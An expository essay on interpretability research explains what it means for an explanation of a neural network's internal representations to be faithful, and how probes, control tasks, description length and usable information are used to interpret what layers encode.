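# What it means for an explanation of an internal representation to be faithful

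## What can it mean to explain an internal representation faithfully?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, each a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent and what the network does with them. They may report that one pattern of numbers indicates that a sentence is in French, or that another makes a chatbot refuse a request. Such a report is an explanation of an internal representation, and it is faithful if it is true of the network.

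An explanation of an internal representation can be true in at least three ways. The property it mentions may be present in the representation. The rest of the network may need nothing from the representation beyond what the explanation mentions. Or the representation may contribute to behaviour in the way the explanation describes. An explanation can be right in one of these ways and wrong in the others, which matters most when nobody can check it against behaviour, as when a model hides a goal.

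### Activations, probes and interventions

Each layer of a network transforms a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. A language model has one activation at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

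In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector h and adds the result back, so h becomes h + f(h). What an early layer adds can therefore stay in the stream until a much later layer uses it, and unrelated pieces of information end up in the same vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that single entries of that vector, or single neurons, frequently represent several concepts at once. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A direction v is a fixed weighting of the entries, and the weighted sum v·h measures how strongly the activation h points in that direction.

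Suppose a toy network's activation at one layer has two entries, h = (s, t). The entry s is +1 or −1, the entry t is +3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally likely. The rest of the network computes sign(s), so the output equals s, and t has no effect on it. In a real model, h would have thousands of entries, and nobody would know beforehand which of them affect the output.

The gentlest way to study an activation is to read it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the recipe: collect activations for labelled inputs, train the probe on some of them, test it on the rest, and count it as successful if its average loss falls below a threshold. The loss here is cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability. A successful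 probe puts a floor under the mutual information between the property Z and the activation,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so the information is at least H(Z) minus the loss. In the toy network both entries are perfectly decodable. Each starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a linear probe removes all of it. (On real models a probe's score needs controls, because an expressive enough probe may learn the task by itself.)

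Researchers can also change an activation while the network runs and watch what follows. Three of these interventions come up constantly:

- Ablation removes a component or a direction, or sets it to a neutral value. Ablate s, and (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3), so the output can no longer depend on what s was. Ablate t, and the output stays the same.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, giving h + αv. Adding 2 along s turns −1 into +1 and flips the output. It also turns +1 into +3, a value that this network never produces on its own.
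- An interchange intervention takes part of the activation from a run on a second input and writes it into the run on the first. Many papers call it activation patching. It only inserts values that the network reaches on some actual input, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out.

Reading an activation and changing it support different conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example in *Position*. If a probe can predict from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the prompts tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would survive a new kind of jailbreak.

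### What an explanation looks like

The simplest explanation is a label on a direction. Someone collects the inputs on which the direction is most active and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how researchers then grade the phrase by how well it predicts where the direction will be active in other text. This grade cannot distinguish a label for what the direction does from a label for something that merely correlates with it.

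A list of features is a longer explanation. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards good reconstruction and sparsity but not readability, and the labels come afterwards. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the list isn't unique, since the same activity can break down into features in more than one way.

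An explanation can also be a sentence. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other turns the text back into an activation. Its developers grade it by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Write ĥ for the rebuilt activation and h̄ for the average activation. Then

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over a set of inputs. An FVE of 1 is perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always answering with the average.

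Finally, an explanation can be an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a circuit with four yes-or-no inputs. It checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two answers match. They show a small neural network that implements this circuit. Two of its hidden units together represent whether the first two inputs match, because the units are equal to each other exactly when those inputs are. Looking at either unit alone would not reveal this. This kind of explanation needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's state represents which variable of the algorithm.

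All of these pair a piece of the network with a description meant for people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, makes the pairing explicit. It defines a concept as a model variable, which takes part in the computation, together with a "semantic card" that holds a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. A researcher can therefore pick the wrong piece of the network, or pick the right piece and describe it wrongly.

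### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce reasonable-sounding accounts of the classifier's decisions, but those accounts need not reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful account of the reasons for it.

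Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The rule also excludes evidence that users do better work when they have the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any of the model's outputs.

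Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no one should expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it explains, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs it will not match the computation. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample to the claim that a method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness instead, for a given model and task or for a region of inputs.

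They don't specify what a degree of faithfulness measures. They acknowledge that "reflects the true reasoning process" is an intuition, and the tests for it measure different things.

### Three senses of faithfulness

Let h(x) be a layer's activation on input x, and let g be everything the network computes after that layer, so the output is g(h(x)). Let ĥ be the activation rebuilt from the explanation alone.

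An explanation is *faithful to the information* if a probe can recover from the activation whatever the explanation places there. For a property Z and a probe p of a stated kind, such as a linear one, this means

E[loss(p(h), Z)] < H(Z),

since H(Z) is the cross-entropy loss of the best guess that ignores the activation. The sense concerns the truth of what the explanation mentions and leaves out how much it omits. The FVE measures the omission, or at least the size of the omitted part in squared distance.

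An explanation is *faithful to the downstream computation* if replacing the activation by what the explanation keeps of it leaves the output of the later layers unchanged. With d a distance between outputs and ε a tolerance,

E[d(g(ĥ), g(h))] ≤ ε.

An explanation is *faithful to causal use* if the role it gives a state is the role the state plays, so that changing the state changes behaviour as the explanation predicts. A role has two ends, what sets the state and what the state then does. Suppose that according to the explanation the state has the value c(x) on input x, and that a(z, x) is the output it predicts on x when the state has the value z. Take the state from any input x′ and write it into the run on x. The explanation is faithful to causal use if

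g(h(x) with the state taken from x′) = a(c(x′), x)

for all the pairs of inputs in question. (Causal abstraction extends the idea to algorithms with many variables.)

Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a feature that they interpreted as "Texas" and that was active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and substituted a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas interpretation had been wrong, this swap could have revealed the error.

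### The senses come apart

In the toy network, h = (s, t) and the output is sign(s). The average activation is zero, and the total variance is 10, with 1 from s and 9 from t.

If an explanation of the activation includes only t, the rebuilt activation is (0, t), the mean squared error is 1, and the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. This score is very good and t is perfectly decodable, but the behaviour is lost because, without s, the later layers receive the same input whether the answer should be +1 or −1. Any fixed guess is then right half the time.

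Another explanation reports only s, so the rebuilt activation is (s, 0). This gives exactly the right output on every input, although the error of 9 and FVE of 0.1 make it look like a failure.

An explanation can therefore score well on squared distance by capturing the large parts of the activation, which are not necessarily the parts the network uses. Small changes to the toy network produce the remaining combinations.

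| Output of the network | The explanation | Linear probe can read it | FVE | Output preserved | Role correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(s) | keeps t: "the output follows t" | yes | 0.9 | no | no |
| sign(s) | keeps s: "the output follows s" | yes | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| s + t | keeps s: "s adds its value to the output" | yes | 0.1 | no | yes |
| sign(s·t) | keeps the sign of s·t: "the output follows it" | no | −1 | yes | yes |
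| sign(s), where t is always 3s | keeps t: "the output follows t" | yes | 1 | yes | no |

When the output is s + t, the claim about s is true. Raising s from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2, as the explanation predicts. But an activation rebuilt from s alone gives an output that is off by 3 every time, because the explanation omits t.

Where the output depends on the product, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than chance, even though the network uses the product. If we rebuild h as (1, 3) when the product is positive and as (−1, 3) when it is negative, the output is correct on every input. But the squared error averages 20 against a variance of 10, so the FVE is −1, which is worse than always predicting the average. A probe that can multiply would decode the product, so this failure of decodability depends on the kind of probe. However, an explanation can also preserve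 the output while making a false claim that no probe would support. Suppose we add the false clause "and the writer is left-handed" to "s is +1". If whatever rebuilds the activation ignores the clause, the output stays the same. Šekrst and Geld make this point about sentences from NLAs.

The last row is the most worrying case. If t always equals 3s, then t determines the whole activation, and both the FVE and the output are perfect. But the explanation is still wrong about what the network does, because replacing t with its value from another input, while leaving s unchanged, has no effect on the output. A second network that outputs sign(t) would give the same output as the first on every input but compute it differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and these two networks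 are a counterexample.

A critic could fairly object that the swap that exposes the error creates states such as (+1, −3), which never arise in this network without intervention, and that behaviour in impossible states perhaps shouldn't count. Madsen and colleagues address this worry with a validity condition in their definition of faithfulness, which requires interventions to belong to a family that the model's training covered. That condition would rule out the swap here, and we could then determine which entry the network uses only by testing it on inputs where s and t differ.

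In each of the last three rows of the table, the explanation passes in two senses and fails in the third. So passing in any two senses doesn't guarantee passing in the remaining one. When the remaining sense is information, this conclusion assumes a linear probe.

### The right state under the wrong label

Suppose now that the network replies to messages and s sets the tone of the reply, warm for +1 and curt for −1. A researcher looks at messages on which s is +1, finds that they are courteous, and labels s "the text is polite". In fact, s depends only on whether the message contains the word "please".

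The politeness label does well on several tests. Politeness is decodable from s, because most polite messages in the sample contain the word *please*. Keeping only s preserves the output. In an interchange intervention, the researcher takes s from a courteous message and splices it into the run on a rude one, and the reply turns warm, as the label predicts. But the label "contains the word *please*" predicts the same warm reply. Repeating the splice a thousand times with messages like these would not distinguish the two labels, because the later layers receive only the value +1 and respond to it the same way whatever produced it.

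A message on which the two labels disagree can show that the politeness label is wrong. "I'd be so grateful if you could send the file" is polite but lacks the word "please", while "Oh please, spare me your excuses" has the word but is rude. On the grateful message, the politeness label predicts +1, but s is −1. Reading s on that message is enough to reveal the error. Splicing s from that message into another run also reveals it, but only because the labels disagree on that message. In the formula for causal use, the error is in c(x′), the value that the explanation assigns to the state on the source input, and it shows only for an x′ on which c is wrong.

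Madsen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The numbers attached to the variable correctly predict what happens when someone changes it, but the label is incomplete. They therefore distinguish *causal* faithfulness, which covers the variable and its numerical effect, from *semantic* faithfulness, which covers the human description. In their terms, the politeness label could be semantically unfaithful even if the explanation it belongs to is causally faithful. The definition of causal use given above is stricter, because the description is part of the role that the explanation gives the state, and a wrong description eventually leads to wrong predictions.

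### When does a state represent something?

Many explanations use the word "represents", as in "this state represents politeness". Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property for a system performing a task, and turns each criterion into a test.

*Information*: the activations bear information about Z. The test is a successful probe, and the criterion matches faithfulness to the information almost exactly.

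The *use* criterion requires that the system use the information about a property Z to perform its task. This is tested with an ablation that meets two conditions. First, it must make every successful probe for Z less certain, as long as the probe is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers decode Z. Second, it must leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the system was using the information. In the toy network, setting s to zero raises the uncertainty of a probe for s from zero to one bit, leaves a probe for t unchanged and ruins the output, so s passes. Setting t to zero does not harm the output, so t fails.

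Harding includes the second condition because one vector carries many kinds of information at once. She imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where the verb should be singular. A researcher erases the activation's information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT becomes unsure of the verb. This shows that BERT uses that information only if the erasure left the activation's information about sentence structure intact.

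The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that the activation be able, at least in principle, to represent Z incorrectly. To test this, researchers change the activation so that probes for Z predict the true label, hold other properties steady, and check whether the output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of speech inside the network should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

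Harding's use and misrepresentation criteria both bear on faithfulness to causal use, but the misrepresentation criterion is more demanding. An ablation that hurts performance shows that a state matters. Hu and colleagues call this causal relevance and distinguish it from causal role, the operation the state carries out, because the same drop in performance can fit several accounts of what the state was doing. A correction, by contrast, tests a specific prediction about a specific value. None of Harding's criteria corresponds to faithfulness to the downstream computation, because a state can represent a property and be used for it while later layers also depend on much else.

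The politeness label is a difficult case for these criteria. One could defend the label by saying that s does represent politeness but misrepresents it on the grateful message. Under Harding's test, whether this defence succeeds depends on the network's task. It succeeds if the task is to reply warmly to polite people, because changing s to +1 on that message improves the output. The same change makes the output worse if the task is to spot the word "please". When two properties always occur together, no ablation can reduce the information about one without reducing the information about the other, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of them the state represents. In either case, the label "please" is better for predicting the network's behaviour on the next message.

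*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition as Harding and related conditions on use, but it drops the third criterion, misrepresentation, on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the criterion but test it by inducing an error, whereas Harding's test repairs one. They count a property as misrepresentable if a researcher can patch information about it into an activation that lacks that information and so make the model wrongly treat the input as having the property.

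### Other uses of the word

Authors who write "faithful" often don't mean exactly any of the three senses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own. They contrast this with *behavioural* faithfulness, which only requires the outputs to agree. Their aim is close to causal use, since they want the explanation to go through the same steps as the model. Which explanation counts as more faithful depends on what "closely match" means. If it means squared distance, the explanation that keeps t beats the one that keeps s by 0.9 to 0.1. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts their definition and raises the separate concern that layer boundaries need not coincide with intelligible units of computation.

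*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an η-faithful interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output stays within an error η of the circuit's. The paper notes that this definition is permissive, since every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself and a single circuit has several interpretations at different levels of abstraction. Šekrst and Geld, by contrast, call an explanation faithful only if it assigns a state the role it actually plays in producing the output.

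Joshi and colleagues make a different distinction, between *ontological faithfulness*, which is accuracy about what is really in the model, and *instrumental adequacy*, which is fitness for a purpose such as prediction or control. In their example, a "deception feature" is instrumentally adequate if intervening on it reliably produces the desired effects, whether or not it corresponds to a real unit of the model's computation. The politeness label is also instrumentally adequate for someone who only wants to switch the warm reply on and off.

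These differences matter in practice because readers tend to assume the strongest meaning. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method could establish with what the wording suggested. Roughly half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's still unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

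## What does it show when a probe can read a property from a layer?

A successful probe shows that an explanation is faithful to the information in a layer. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a powerful enough probe can decode nearly any property of a text from nearly any layer. How to interpret a probe's score therefore depends on what researchers compare it with.

### Training and scoring a probe

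*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) follows a typical recipe. The researchers run labelled sentences through a frozen model such as Llama-3.1-8B and keep the activation h at the last token. Each label z is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one. The probe consists of a weight vector w and an offset b, and it gives the sentence a probability σ(w·h + b) of being grammatical, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise

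−(1/N) Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖².

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. The researchers tune the penalty's strength, α, on separate data. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Studies differ in how they train probes and measure their performance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages the activations over all the tokens in a text, trains one linear probe per layer, and reports the first layer at which accuracy reaches 60%. Some researchers use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, as the probe because it can pick up properties that no single direction encodes. Most studies report accuracy on held-out examples. Others report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random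 negative one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

When a probe is right 97% of the time, the network may have computed the property, the probe may have learned to compute it from whatever the activation retains of the input, or the property may have been evident on the input's surface. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features in the earliest layers. The two dominant ones respond to derogatory language, and each appears in about half the prompts. A list of insults might therefore have produced many of the same classifications.

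### Untrained networks

An obvious comparison is with an untrained network of the same design, whose weights are random. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison using LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before transformers. They trained MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and, in a harder task with 1,327 labels, its grammatical role in the sentence. When trained on all the data, probes on the untrained LSTM scored within 3 points of probes on the best trained model for parts of speech, and within 8 points on the harder task.

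Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained states preserved the identities of nearby words, and that the probes memorised which combinations of words went with which tags. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the untrained network did worse than those on any trained network, and worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. The untrained states held the input words in scrambled form, and a probe with enough examples could learn the tags from that.

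Recent studies of larger models report wider gaps between trained and untrained models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four simple kinds of probe on its twelfth layer to separate true statements from false ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. Training therefore put the distinction in a form that simple probes can read, but the comparison doesn't show whether the distinction is truth or something correlated with truth in those statements. Scores on untrained models can also stay above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched single entries of activations for readable features and got average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 on trained ones. The paper attributes the above-chance scores on untrained models to similarities between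 input words, which survive the random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, tests findings against the null hypothesis that a randomised network would give the same result. For probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

### Control tasks

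An untrained network changes the activations and keeps the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did the opposite. They kept the activations and replaced the task with a meaningless one of the same form. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, a tag drawn at random. Every occurrence of the word then kept that tag, so "walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No model could have learned these tags from language. The probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

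selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They ran their experiments on ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018. These are the results for its first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

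The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLP does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is little evidence about ELMo. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigned each word type to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP did better on this control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably widen the gap between real and control accuracy, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

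Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover from that layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that this penalises memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at lookup. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on such a task, although another test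 in the paper indicated that the method learned little by itself. Both objections seem fair. Selectivity shows how well the probe could have done from word identity alone, but not whether it relied on word identity.

### Description length

Two probes with equal accuracy may have needed very different amounts of effort to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations h₁, …, hₙ but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as short a message as possible. With K possible labels and no model, she needs n log₂ K bits. If both of them already had a probe p, she would need only

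−Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

which is the cross-entropy loss in bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to pay for that too. Voita and Titov calculate the cost in two ways.

In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without a model. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with the blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. The total is

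t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe after i blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks are cheap.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob start from a shared prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The length is

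KL(β‖α) − E Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

where E averages over weights drawn from β. The KL divergence, a measure of how far β has moved from α, is the price of the probe. Units that don't earn their price drop out during training.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context yet, a standard MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the real tags without a model. One layer up, it took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the embeddings, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight,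 while the code was shorter for the real task, as it should be, in all ten.

Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. For parts of speech in a larger dataset, accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings. The online codes were 192 kilobits for ELMo and 294 for the random version. However, a short code doesn't rule out a surface property, because a label that depends on a single word is about the easiest kind to compress if the word is easy to recover from the activation.

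### Why "the layer contains it" says so little

So far "the layer contains the property" has sounded like a claim that could easily turn out to be false. Pimentel and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that it is nearly always true. They define probing as estimating the mutual information I(Z; h) between a property and an activation, and their argument needs only the data-processing inequality. For any function c,

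I(Z; c(h)) ≤ I(Z; h),

because processing a signal can lose information about Z but can't add any. A layer's activations h are themselves a function of the input X, so I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X). Now assume that no two inputs produce the same activations. Then some function recovers X from h, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; h). The two quantities are therefore equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the raw text, whatever the property is.

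Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption informally, arguing that two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one different prompts give different activations at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts pairwise in several models, around 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the activations of a single layer of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position, from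 left to right, until one reproduced the stored activation.

The theorem covers untrained networks, so a network with random weights holds as much information about its input as a trained one does. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one must therefore measure something other than the amount of information. The argument also applies to the model's own future answer. If a model always picks its most probable next token, its answer is a function of the prompt, so its first layer already "contains" the answer before the model has computed it.

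Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train, since the probe with the lowest loss gives the highest lower bound on the mutual information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe finding the structure and learning the task. Their experiments suggest that this view is incomplete. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and calculated how much more information BERT's activations gave about parts of speech in eleven languages. The gain was positive in only five. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because a BERT activation determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Their probes couldn't extract the information with the training data available. They concluded that the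 field should find a rigorous definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition a few months earlier. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. For an analyst who can't break it, they contain next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of functions that the reader can use to make predictions, and define

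H_V(Z | h) = the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any function in V achieves from h,

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h),

where H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without seeing h. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the amount that a perfectly trained linear probe would gain. Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate the quantity from a limited sample, with an error bound that depends on how complex V is. Ordinary mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for large vectors.

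Computation can create usable information, because usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. In the toy network, the activation (s, t) determines the sign of s·t, but a linear probe cannot read that sign, so the linear usable information is zero. If the next layer outputs the product of s and t, the linear usable information rises to one bit, even though the layer adds no new information about the input. A trained network seems to do this on a large scale, and the comparisons with untrained networks detect this effect.

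A successful probe shows that a particular reader, such as a linear classifier, can extract a property from a layer. A sentence such as "layer 12 encodes grammaticality" therefore has no definite truth value until someone names the reader. This dependence on the reader also explains why a probe's failure is hard to interpret. Nikolaou and colleagues note that when a probe fails on a language model, missing information is not the reason. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point.

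### Which reader?

The choice of probe can greatly change the result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, for the answers it would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which can combine activations from many tokens, reached 87.98%, while the same design trained on random labels reached 28.24%. Someone using only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations did not yet contain the eventual answer.

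Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the choice of reader should follow from the research goal. If the goal is to build an alarm that goes off when a model is about to refuse a request, the right reader is the alarm, and it doesn't matter whether the model could read the signal. This matters a great deal for explaining the model, because information can affect the output only if something later in the network extracts it. The later layers are therefore the natural candidate. Harding's test for use, which requires probes that plausibly stand in for the way later layers decode a property, relies on the same idea.

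Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access to information is in question. They applied this to syntax in BERT and two similar models. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words, so their probe was an attention head with newly trained weights that predicted a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and far less from an untrained network. An earlier type of probe, which treats each pair of words symmetrically, extracted only 23 bits, so it had underestimated how much of this information attention heads could access.

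They are careful to say "could". They tested BERT's actual attention heads, with their own weights, and none produced patterns that closely resembled syntax trees. The information may be spread over several heads, or BERT may not use it in this form.

Using the later layers as the reader can also make V too large. At the first layer of a deep model, the later layers are nearly the whole network and can compute nearly anything the model can, so almost every property counts as usable again. Restricting V to the next component avoids this, but then a property that takes three layers to extract looks absent. Causal abstraction faces a similar trade-off when researchers decide how complicated an alignment map may be. Fixing the later layers' weights at their real values changes the question from what the network could read to what it does read, which no probe can answer.

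### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Linear probes with a weight penalty are still common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to check them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses Hewitt and Liang's original construction, with one random tag per word type. Description length is also still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses Xu and colleagues' measure to compare networks.

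However, the control has often become weaker. Many papers now shuffle the labels across examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification on 13 models and got an average accuracy of 0.332, against 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. It treats the difference as evidence that the probe isn't just separating arbitrary classes. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a very large probe would score at chance on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang's random tags show how much a probe can memorise because each word keeps its tag across sentences, which gives the probe a pattern that carries over. Shuffling labels mostly catches leaks between training and test data and mistakes about the level of chance.

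Some papers have adapted the original idea to the shortcuts in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is even, swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes did no better than predictions based on position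 alone.

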